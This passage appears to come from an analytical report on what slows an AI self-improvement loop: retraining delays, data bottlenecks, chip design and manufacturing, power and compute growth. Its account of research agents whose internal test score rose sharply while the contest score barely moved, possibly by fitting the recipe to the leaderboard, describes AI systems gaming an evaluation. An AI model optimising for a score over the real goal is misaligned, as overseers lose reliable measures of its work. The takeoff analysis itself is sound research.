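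The target was a public Nvidia contest in solving logic puzzles. The agents also had an internal test, which they could run without submitting anything.

| Round | Internal test | Contest leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries, just behind the best human submission at 0.87. Live Science calls the improvement modest, which is fair. With the same number of agents, the gain in leaderboard score fell from 0.04 over the first two rounds to 0.02 over the last two.

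The third round shows why evaluation belongs in the cost of a new model. The agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by training on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For the fourth round, the system told its agents to accept a lower internal score if the leaderboard score went up, and they made their last gain by rebalancing the data. Some of that gain may not be real, because the system checked the leaderboard score after every round and could have fitted its recipe to that score.

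Mistakes caused by noise are easier to catch when experiments are cheap. With a model the size of GPT-2, researchers can repeat a run many times and average out the noise. Shi and colleagues estimate very roughly that an experiment at their scale costs 1,000 times as much, so each repeat uses up money that could have gone to testing a new idea.

Shi and colleagues report several weeks of work on clusters of H200 chips but give no total in chip-hours or dollars. If each of the 32 agents had used one eight-chip server for a week, the four rounds would have taken 43,000 chip-hours, or about $130,000 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of the agents' own inference. A company could afford that many times over. For a frontier model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, using the earlier figure of $56 million for a small amount of reinforcement learning, 32 trials would cost $1.8 billion, more than the pretraining.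 Shi and colleagues also ran their system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but they had no human results to compare with and make no claim about quality at those sizes.

The system ran a research loop, in which each round's results guided the next, but not a self-improvement loop. The fourth round produced a model that was better at logic puzzles, but that model was never used as one of the researchers. Every round started from the same base model and code, and only the written instructions carried over. Shi and colleagues had tried letting agents build on each other's unfinished work, but errors accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped.

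## How retraining slows a self-improvement loop

A better pretraining method helps only the next model, so a common objection to the idea of a software intelligence explosion is that each generation must wait for a training run, however fast AI systems do research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, treat this wait as one of two main bottlenecks, alongside expensive experiments, but think developers could work around both. Davidson estimated the delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a research note whose conclusions he calls tentative.

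### From five doublings to six

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His rough median estimate is five doublings, though he says the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. The estimate depends on an uncertain figure for the returns to research and doesn't account for training time.

The company in the earlier example takes nine months to improve its software and three months to train a model. To double the pace of the whole cycle, it has to halve both steps. Five doublings of software make its AI researchers capable enough to do the nine months of work in four and a half. But the training run still takes three months, because the company put every gain into a better model and used as much training compute as before. To cut the run to six weeks, it needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to train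 an equally good model with half the compute.

The cost of that extra doubling depends on how fast progress was going to accelerate. If the first doubling takes one month and the pace doubles every *N* doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/*N*) times as long as the one before. An endless series of doublings then takes

1 / (1 − 2^(−1/*N*))

months in total. This comes to 7.7 months when *N* is 5 and 9.2 months when *N* is 6, so retraining adds about a fifth. In the most aggressive case Davidson considers, software has to double only once before the pace doubles. Retraining turns that one into two, and the total rises from 2 months to 3.4, an increase of 71%. The company spends one doubling on shorter training runs in both cases, but in the aggressive case this is half of its software gains and not a sixth.

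Real software can't keep doubling forever. When progress reaches "infinity" in these models, it represents hitting some limit that the models don't include.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a Forethought simulation from August 2025, uses the same rule but replaces *N* with *N* + 1. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year or less in 57% of simulations with this adjustment and 56% without it. Retraining doesn't lower the figure because the rule makes progress slow down more gradually as well as speed up more gradually. When progress slows, a company can use longer training runs. The simulation's estimate of the starting speed already included training time, so the comparison measures only the effect of later changes in run length.

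### From five months to sixteen

Davidson's second approach gives a much longer delay. He models a company that has just used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that can fully automate AI research. The company then uses half of the same compute to run AI researchers that look for better algorithms, and the other half to keep training the model with the latest algorithms.

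The model adds up effective training compute, weighting each FLOP by how efficient the algorithms were when the company used it. A FLOP of further training counts as one at the start and as four after 60 days, because the algorithms have improved. But half the company's compute performs only 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training in that time, so the total grows from 1 × 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. Davidson assumes that the productivity of the AI researchers rises in proportion to this total, so the loop starts slowly and then speeds up.

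In the version without retraining, all the compute goes to research, and each new algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity in each version. The starting pace is how long software would take to double if the AI workforce stayed as it was on the first day.

| Doublings before the pace doubles | Starting pace (months per doubling) | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
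|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If software must double three times before the pace doubles, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining, 16 months if the first training run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. The bottom row is an exception, but it assumes that software starts out doubling every two weeks and accelerates steeply.

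The two approaches give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the period before full automation. In the first, AI takes over research gradually, and the company shortens its training runs as progress speeds up. By the time progress is ten times as fast as today, a 100-day run has become a 10-day run. In the second, progress is already about ten times as fast, but a training run still takes 100 days. The more suddenly AI automates research, the more realistic the second approach becomes.

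A company that saw progress speeding up would have good reason to shorten its training runs. If efficiency doubles every month, the best run length is 44 days under the Epoch AI formula given earlier. For a model due on a fixed date, a 100-day run would give 37% less effective compute than a 44-day run.

This is what a developer should do under the formula's assumptions, but real developers may behave differently. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares Epoch AI's reasoning with past training runs. The runs' lengths are consistent with all but the shortest of the upper limits implied by that reasoning, but the data don't support Epoch AI's account of how developers choose a length.

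### How far the wait can shrink

Both of Davidson's approaches require that training can be split freely across chips. A training run is a long series of updates to the weights, and each update builds on the one before. If a better algorithm halves the number of updates, the run takes half as long on the same chips. If it halves the work in each update, each chip gets a smaller piece of work and spends a larger share of its time exchanging data. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't divide the work well enough.

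Reinforcement learning could be harder to shorten. Suppose a model practises on tasks that take it a day to attempt, and training needs 50 rounds of attempts and updates. The training would take 50 days however many chips the company had, unless the company updated the model before the attempts finished or found shorter tasks that taught the same skills. This problem could grow as AI systems take on longer research projects.

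A cycle therefore probably has some minimum length. Ord proves that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time if every cycle takes at least some fixed amount of time. If each cycle improves the system by a constant factor, growth instead settles into a fast exponential. This rules out the vertical line in Davidson's model but still allows enormous change. For example, if a cycle took at least a month and each one doubled the system's capability on some scale, a year of cycles could multiply that capability by up to 4,096.

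The toy model also assumes that the company can keep training the same AI model, so it keeps the benefit of the first 10²⁹ FLOP. The AI researcher Ege Erdil made a version in which the company must start each new model from scratch. Davidson mentions this version without giving its results, but a rough calculation shows why starting again is slower. On day 60, algorithms are four times as efficient as at the start. If the company began a new model that day with half its compute, the model would need 50 days to match the original's 10²⁹ effective FLOP. By then, on day 110, the continually trained model would already have passed 2.5 × 10²⁹.

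Continual training is reasonable for improvements such as better data or better reinforcement learning. It works less well for a new architecture, because weights from one architecture usually don't fit another. Yet the largest gains in pretraining efficiency since 2012 seem to have come from a change of architecture. Distilling the old model into the new one would help the new model catch up with the old one but not overtake it.

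Research can also continue during a training run, though Davidson's first approach leaves this out for simplicity. Overlapping the two shortens the cycle, but each model still lacks everything that researchers discover after its run begins. If efficiency doubled every month, algorithms would improve almost tenfold during a 100-day run. The older model would also have to do all the research until the new one was ready.

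In a November 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that much of the improvement in Gemini 4 came from investments and bets the company had made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. This rough indication of the present lag is longer than a typical training run because an idea also has to be tested before the run and evaluated after it.

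Davidson considers the version without retraining appropriate for improvements that don't have to wait for a new training run, which include better prompts, better tools, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. A real company would make both kinds of improvement, so in the case with three doublings, its explosion would probably take between 5 and 16 months. Gains from scaffolds and faster kernels tend to level off while the model stays the same, which suggests a time closer to 16 months unless post-training can improve a model much more than it has so far.

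### Whether the wait has shortened in 2026

Frontier training runs have been getting longer since 2020, which is evidence against the more optimistic of the two approaches, in which runs shorten before AI research is fully automated. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, so a company that shortened its runs would need many more chips to keep its training compute growing at the same rate.

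Developers rarely publish how long their runs take, so the trend may have reversed in 2026 without outsiders noticing. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report the length of their cycles, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies still do large pretraining runs. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 as the company's largest so far, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*.

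The time between flagship AI releases has fallen quickly. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven AI companies and found 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average company went from one release every seven months in 2024 to one every eight weeks in early 2026.

The average hides large differences between companies. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suggested in June 2026 that even weak self-improvement should let companies that have it release models faster and faster. He thought this was already visible at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked release dates and found that the pace was increasing at two companies but not at three others. Google has since released four Gemini 4 models within a few months, and Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves,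 says DeepMind chief* reports that Kavukcuoglu partly credits AI self-improvement for the faster pace.

A release isn't necessarily a new generation, since developers often reuse a base model. They can also train several models in parallel and space out the announcements, and competition gives them a reason to release small updates early. Frequent releases therefore show that companies use short cycles more, but not whether the long cycles have become shorter.

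How much each release improves on the last also matters. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If releases come twice as often but the score keeps rising at the same rate, each release brings half as much improvement.

### New techniques arrive without examples

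The need for training data is a second source of delay, which would remain even if training runs were instant. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson's concern is what happens when AI systems invent techniques that no human has written about. He isn't worried about the total quantity of data, because better algorithms need less of it to reach the same capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

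Today's models learned how the transformer works from a huge number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. They needed that many examples because they learn much less from each one than people do. If an AI system invents a replacement for the transformer, no comparable material will exist, and adding a few papers about it to the next model's training data won't be enough for that model to learn the technique properly. The company would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, and models often learn less from AI-written examples than from human-written ones.

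Davidson calls this extra cost a "paradigm tax". An AI system might match human researchers on the methods it learned from them but fall behind on the methods it invented. If the tax is too high, a company may avoid a promising technique, which also slows progress.

Data quality causes a similar problem. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering out bad examples and paying experts to produce good ones. Once a model is better than the experts, it has to create better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports guesses that AI companies already use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If that share doubled, a quarter less compute would be left for everything else.

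Davidson argues that data problems lengthen each step but don't stop the acceleration. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months. If data problems make each one 50% longer, they take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and each step still takes three quarters as long as the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

This works only if the delay shrinks along with the step. If building a set of examples took two months every time, the same steps would take 10, 8 and 6.5 months, and no later step could take less than two months. This is the kind of minimum cycle time that Ord describes. Davidson reasonably answers that companies would work on better learning methods until models could master a new technique from few examples, and the delay would disappear. But how soon that would happen is a guess. He also accepts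 that a shortage of data could significantly delay the full automation of AI research.

### The more sceptical case

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects data to cause much longer delays. He told Transformer that AI research requires many skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, so even a model that learns very efficiently can't get it from existing data. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such obstacles to lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

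Peter McIntyre says a version of this problem already affects his company, Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments for frontier AI companies. It needs experts in attacking AI systems to design its tasks, and few such people exist. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Reed (2026) makes the argument most fully in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He points out that for most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. A model can read any number of biographies of presidents without learning how to win an election. He concludes that AI companies can get the missing data only by putting their systems to work across the economy.

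Reed makes an exception for programming, where the text people leave behind is the work itself. This weakens his case against a software loop, since so much of AI research is programming. AI companies also have complete access to their automated researchers' work environment. They can record every experiment, study each failure and ask their own staff for help. His argument therefore gives more reason to expect delays in medicine, management or war than in AI research.

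One of Reed's points does apply to the loop, however. Automated researchers need a reliable way to tell whether a new learning algorithm is better, and test scores can mislead them. Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The problem is worst for the biggest decisions. A company learns whether it was right to try a new pretraining method only after a large run, and Google's recent decisions of this kind took six or seven months to show results. Even a company that makes a dozen such decisions a year gets only a dozen examples of good or bad judgement for a model to learn from.

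## Designing better chips and building more of them

A better chip is no use until a factory has made it and it is running in a data centre. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that manufacturing takes many months, or years if a company has to build a new factory. Hardware also costs more than software. Training Grok 4 cost around $500 million, while the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion by Epoch AI's estimate.

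AI could speed up hardware progress by designing better chips for existing factories to make, or by helping to build and run more factories. Design is mostly desk work, so AI agents can already do some of it, but construction needs people or robots.

### From a design to a working chip

Chip designers start with the architecture, which sets how much arithmetic the chip can do, how much memory it has and how data moves between the two. They then describe the circuit in detail at register-transfer level (RTL), usually in a language such as Verilog. Physical design turns the RTL into a layout that positions every component and wire. After final checks on timing and electrical interference, the team sends the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out.

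The factory, or fab, builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, estimates that this takes about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and that packaging and testing take another six weeks. Packaging an AI chip includes connecting the compute silicon to stacks of fast memory. Engineers then test the first samples and write software for them, and they often have to correct the design and make the chip again before mass production.

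OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent example of how long it takes to design and produce a chip. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of the work to mid-2024 and tape-out to about 16 months later, while OpenAI (2026) gives nine months from initial design to tape-out. The first chips came back from the factory in May 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), and OpenAI planned to begin deploying them by the end of the year.

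| Stage | Rough dates | Months | What AI can speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and architecture | Mid-2024 to early 2025 | 7 | Comparing designs |
| RTL, layout and checks | Early to late 2025 | 9 | Writing and testing RTL, some of the layout |
| Making the first chips | Late 2025 to May 2026 | 6 | Very little |
| Testing, software and preparing for production | May to December 2026 | 7 | Software, but not physical tests |

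Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'* quotes Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, as saying that the work started in November 2025. That date doesn't fit, because it would leave six months for both a nine-month design and the manufacturing. Ho was probably thinking of a later part of the project.

The cost of designing a chip is hard to estimate. The consultancy International Business Strategies has put it at about $590 million for a chip on a 3-nanometre process. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that TSMC uses this kind of process to make Jalapeño. OpenAI's own team averaged fewer than 100 people. If each cost $1 million a year, 20 months of their work would cost less than $170 million. That figure excludes the work of OpenAI's partner Broadcom, the design software, and the masks, which are the patterned plates a fab uses to print each layer.

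Making each chip costs much less. If a wafer costs $20,000 and fits about 60 chips of the largest size a fab can print, and half of them work, the silicon costs about $670 per working chip. Memory, packaging and the data centre add a lot more. The New Carlisle data centre cost about $50,000 per H100's worth of computing power.

A company pays to design a chip only once, and $590 million spread over 500,000 chips is about $1,200 each. So even if design were free, a large cluster would be only slightly cheaper. AI's help is worth more if it produces a better chip, or the same chip sooner.

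### AlphaChip and the dispute over layout

Layout is the part of chip design where Google has used AI the longest and where experts have argued most about whether it works. Google's AlphaChip, introduced in 2020, uses reinforcement learning to position a chip's largest blocks, many of which are memory. A good arrangement keeps the wires short and leaves enough room for them. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and gets a score for the finished arrangement. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google reported that AlphaChip could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those by human experts.

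Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested the method independently in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. Google had published some code in January 2022, but they found that it came without the data and was too incomplete to reproduce the *Nature* results. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, drew on two outside evaluations and concluded that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps.

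AlphaChip's developers responded in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They object that Cheng's team never ran the method as the *Nature* paper described it, because the team didn't first train the system on earlier chips, used much less compute and stopped training too early. They also point to Google's use of AlphaChip on three more generations of its AI chips, the TPUs, and on its Axion processors. They report that with each TPU generation, AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin.

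Google's continued use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that it helps, since the company has little reason to put bad layouts on chips it buys in huge numbers. But it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody can call Google's claims wrong, but Google could have published results on public benchmarks. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how much of the benefit comes from AI and how much ordinary layout software could provide.

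AlphaChip probably shortens the design schedule only modestly. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* cites Google's claim that the system saves thousands of hours of human effort for each TPU generation. A team of 100 people working 40-hour weeks puts in 4,000 hours a week, so saving 8,000 hours would bring the tape-out forward by about two weeks at most, unless the rest of the team had been waiting for the layout.

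### How much AI shortened Jalapeño's design

OpenAI used language models across much more of the design. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the usual time is 18 months to two years, so nine months is at most half that. The nine months cover only the work from the first RTL to tape-out, not the months of hiring and architecture before that.

AI is only one reason for the short schedule. OpenAI also credits its hardware and software engineers, who designed the system together, and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Ho mentions a very talented team and "pragmatic trade-offs", such as avoiding stacked silicon and optical connections inside the package. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so the effects of these causes can't be separated. Ho won't promise that the next chip will take nine months, but he says it should take less time than it would without AI.

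The models helped most where chip design looks like programming. OpenAI's engineers used XLS, an open-source tool that started at Google, to describe parts of the chip in something close to ordinary code. XLS turns this code into Verilog. The models could write and change the code, and the engineers could test the results. AI contributed much less to the physical design, which still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años*. For the final checks before tape-out, OpenAI used the industry's standard software because Ho sees no real alternative yet.

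AI-guided layout optimisation made some of the chip's matrix-multiplication units 10% smaller than a version that people had optimised. If those units took up 40% of the chip, this would free 4% of its area.

The models also improved during the project. Infobae reports that engineers started with models such as o3 and by the end were using forerunners of GPT-6 Astra, which worked directly in Verilog and could nearly operate some design tools on their own. Work on the next chip will therefore start with much better models than work on Jalapeño did.

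AI was also useful once the first chips arrived. In one test, OpenAI's models rewrote the code for an attention operation, a central part of a language model, and raised its performance from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This 287-fold gain is a poor measure of how the models compare with good engineers because the starting point was so low. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) provides a better comparison, reporting that AI-written code for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. Three models that the team hadn't originally planned to support were also running well within two months.

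The faster design shortened the whole project by only 24–34%, based on the rough timeline above. Getting from the first hires to deployment takes about 29 months on that timeline, and would have taken 38 to 44 months if the stage from RTL to tape-out had taken 18 to 24. Even if AI finished that stage in a day, the other stages would still take 20 months.

A chip designed quickly may also need a revision. Jalapeño's revised version reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first, a gain that Tom's Hardware considers more typical of a new generation than of a revision. The publication suspects the first version contained oversights, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether people or AI made them.

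### What Jalapeño adds to the loop

In OpenAI's tests on three open-weight models, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as comparable Nvidia systems, and responded 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and invited Shan and colleagues, who write for the firm, to benchmark the chip in its labs.

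Work per watt matters most to a company that is short of power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's GB300 at 1,400, so one Jalapeño does about three quarters as much work as one GB300 on Kimi K2.5, the largest model in the tests. A company with plenty of power but room for only a fixed number of chips would do better with the GB300. However, each GB300 contains two large compute dies, so Jalapeño may still do more work per wafer. Nvidia has since started shipping its next generation, Rubin, which will probably reduce Jalapeño's lead in work per watt.

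OpenAI didn't design its Jalapeño chip for training new models, so it still depends on Nvidia and others for that, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). But much of what a self-improvement loop needs is inference, including running the agents that do the research. Jalapeño could also handle the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its attempts. Moving this work to Jalapeño can free Nvidia chips for training or experiments.

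### How long a better chip takes to matter

A company can deploy new software to all its chips within days, but a new chip helps only where the company installs it. The old chips keep running because they still do useful work.

Suppose a new chip does twice as much work as the old one for the same price and power. A company has no spare power, so it can't add chips, and it replaces a fifth of its original fleet each year. After *t* years its total compute is

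1 + 0.2*t*

times what it was, so it takes five years to double, when the last old chip goes. If the company has enough power to keep its old chips and add the same number of new ones each year, total compute is 1 + 0.4*t* and doubles in two and a half years.

AI companies are growing much faster than this. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and every addition is the new kind, total compute after *t* years is

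1 + 2 × (2.5^*t* − 1),

which doubles in a little over five months.

| How the company buys chips | Time to double with old chips | Time to double with new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces 20% of the original fleet a year, no growth | Never | 5 years |
| Keeps old chips and adds 20% of the original fleet a year | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Keeps old chips and grows the fleet 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 5 months |

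These times start when the new chip is available in quantity, so they exclude the years of design and manufacturing. Better chip designs are also more valuable to a company that is building out quickly. In the last row, more than half of the company's chips are new after a year, and it has 1.6 times as much compute as it would have had with the old design. In the company that doesn't grow, the same chip adds only 20% over that year.

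The size of an order also determines how often a new design is worth making. If a company plans to spend $20 billion on chips and a new design costs $590 million, a chip that is 2% better saves only $400 million. The chip would have to be about 3% better to cover the cost of the design. Discussing OpenAI's plans, Ho similarly told Tom's Hardware that a 2% improvement is "not worth it to change a fleet". He doubts that OpenAI will follow one nine-month design immediately with another, because the underlying technology won't be ready. If AI makes design cheaper, smaller improvements become worthwhile, but large ones still depend on better manufacturing processes, memory and packaging.

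### What it takes to build a fab

A better design gets more computing out of each wafer, but it doesn't increase the number of wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first fab in Arizona in April 2021 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. TSMC planned to spend $65 billion on its first three Arizona fabs, or about $22 billion each. In March 2025 it raised the total to $165 billion, which covers six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

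Its first fab in Japan was built more quickly but makes less advanced chips. Construction started in April 2022, the building opened in February 2024, and mass production began ten months later, in December. Faster construction would shorten only part of this wait, because a finished building still has to be filled with machines, and engineers have to adjust hundreds of manufacturing steps until enough of the chips work.

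Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. In 2024 it recorded sales of 44 of these machines for €8.3 billion, or about €190 million each. It gets their mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. If several chipmakers wanted to double their advanced fabs at once, ASML and Zeiss would have to expand first.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already booked its entire 2026 memory output. Packaging is a separate process with its own plants and machines. Each finished chip needs compute silicon, memory and packaging, so if the supply of compute silicon doubles while memory grows by 30%, the industry can make only about 30% more of the same chip. Designers can use less memory per chip, but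 models may then run more slowly.

Output can still rise quickly when fabs and packaging lines already exist. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. No fab started that spring could have produced these chips, so the extra capacity must have already existed or been close to completion. A fab can also raise its yield, the share of chips that work. Going from 60% to 75% gives 25% more working chips from the same wafers, so this may be one of the quickest ways for AI to increase production.

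### Data centres and the wait for power

Finished chips need data centres to run in, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that delivered chips may take additional time to come online. Data centres take less time to build than fabs. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Since mid-2024, the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven. At those rates, power grows about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.3-fold, so computing per watt at the record sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

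Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while new transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight. It also found that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and estimated that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data-centre projects.

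These delays are expensive. If the value of everything at New Carlisle fell evenly to zero over five years, a finished site without power would lose about $580 million a month. The true figure would be lower because buildings last longer than chips, but such losses help explain why companies pay extra for their own generators. xAI ran its first Memphis data centre partly on gas turbines, which let it start sooner but led to a dispute over air-pollution permits.

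Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy, counted at least 25 US data-centre projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, as much as four data centres the size of New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, so cancellations on this scale set back the build-out but are not enough to stop it. Developers can also move a rejected project to another town, though this delays it.

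Companies have started making promises to reduce opposition to data centres. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes OpenAI's plans for a data centre in Georgia that would pay for its own infrastructure and energy, recycle its cooling water and undergo a public audit every year. Friar is OpenAI's finance chief, so this is the company's own account.

### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

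The world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research. More recent figures are lower. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

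The figures cover different periods, and the older one includes the surge in orders after ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the new rate holds, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too, since most of it will be recent. Growth may have slowed further within the period, but Epoch AI can't yet tell a real slowdown from a pause between chip generations. The estimate doesn't include Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, because Nvidia hadn't recorded any sales of them by the end of July.

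This growth comes from both better chips and more of them. In one quarter, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful. On a logarithmic scale, more chips accounted for 72% of the increase and better chips for 28%. One quarter at one supplier can't represent the whole industry, but in this case an AI system that only designed better chips would have addressed the smaller source of growth.

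Even at these rates, some of the largest imagined projects are years away. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI compute at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. The 100-day, 10²⁹ FLOP training run discussed earlier would need about 12 million H100s at full speed, most of that total. A company with 10% of the world's compute could do it alone only if the world had about 120 million. Growing from 15 million to 120 million would take 2.3 years at 2.5-fold a year or 1.7 years at 3.3-fold. Real training runs reach only a fraction of full speed, so the wait would be longer.

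A leading company can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. But if a company with a tenth of the world's compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would own all of it in just under five years. Well before then, its growth would have to slow to the industry's pace of building, even if it could afford more. Cunningham and colleagues note that power, capital or the wider economy may limit future growth in compute.

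### Whether AI and robots could shorten the wait

These times could be shortened. TSMC could build faster with more workers and machines, and a government that made fabs a priority could speed up permits. Forethought expects companies to start with software, where improvements are quickest, and as those run out, to move on to the next quickest, such as new chip designs that existing factories can make without refitting. It also expects them to look for faster ways to build factories. Forethought thinks the hardware loops are more likely to keep accelerating than the software loop, and that they too are far from physical limits.

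Robots could make the largest difference to construction. Suppose a new fab takes 42 months: 24 to construct the building and 18 to install machines and get production working. Robots that built four times as fast would cut the total to 24 months. If AI and robots also halved the other 18 months, the fab would take 15 months, which is still longer than most of the software cycles in this field.

Robots aren't ready to take over chip production. Forethought calls robotics a relatively slow area of AI progress and expects chip production to be the last loop that AI automates. It also expects chip technology to be harder to automate than AI research. Specialists pass on much of the knowledge in person, and most of them don't work at AI companies. The work is also more varied, and many of the tests have to happen in the physical world.

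Physical tests limit how quickly even a very capable AI researcher could improve a manufacturing process. If a wafer takes 20 weeks to go through the fab, a researcher who has to see the finished chip before choosing the next change can complete fewer than three rounds of experiments a year. Engineers can test many variations at once and learn some things from unfinished wafers. Better simulations would help more because they could replace some of the rounds. But simulations also need real measurements, especially for a new process.

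Even if a machine began designing a better one as soon as it existed, as I. J. Good imagined, its first new chip would therefore take a long time to arrive. Forethought's more gradual scenario seems more realistic for hardware. In that scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes very fast only later, as the delays shrink.

Hardware that people have already ordered may matter sooner. In Davidson's three-doubling case, a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would take 5 to 16 months. If the world's compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 in 5 months and 3.4 in 16, mostly from fabs and data centres that companies had started building before the explosion.

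## Paying for more compute out of AI revenue

When an AI company builds a better model, it earns more revenue or attracts more investment, and it spends the money on compute to improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-evident that this loop already exists at individual AI companies, and they think it could speed up AI progress even without much effect on the wider economy.

Anthropic's 2026 securities filing, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public, shows this loop in unusual detail. According to a reading of the filing on the blog thezvi, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

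### Anthropic's revenue and compute bill

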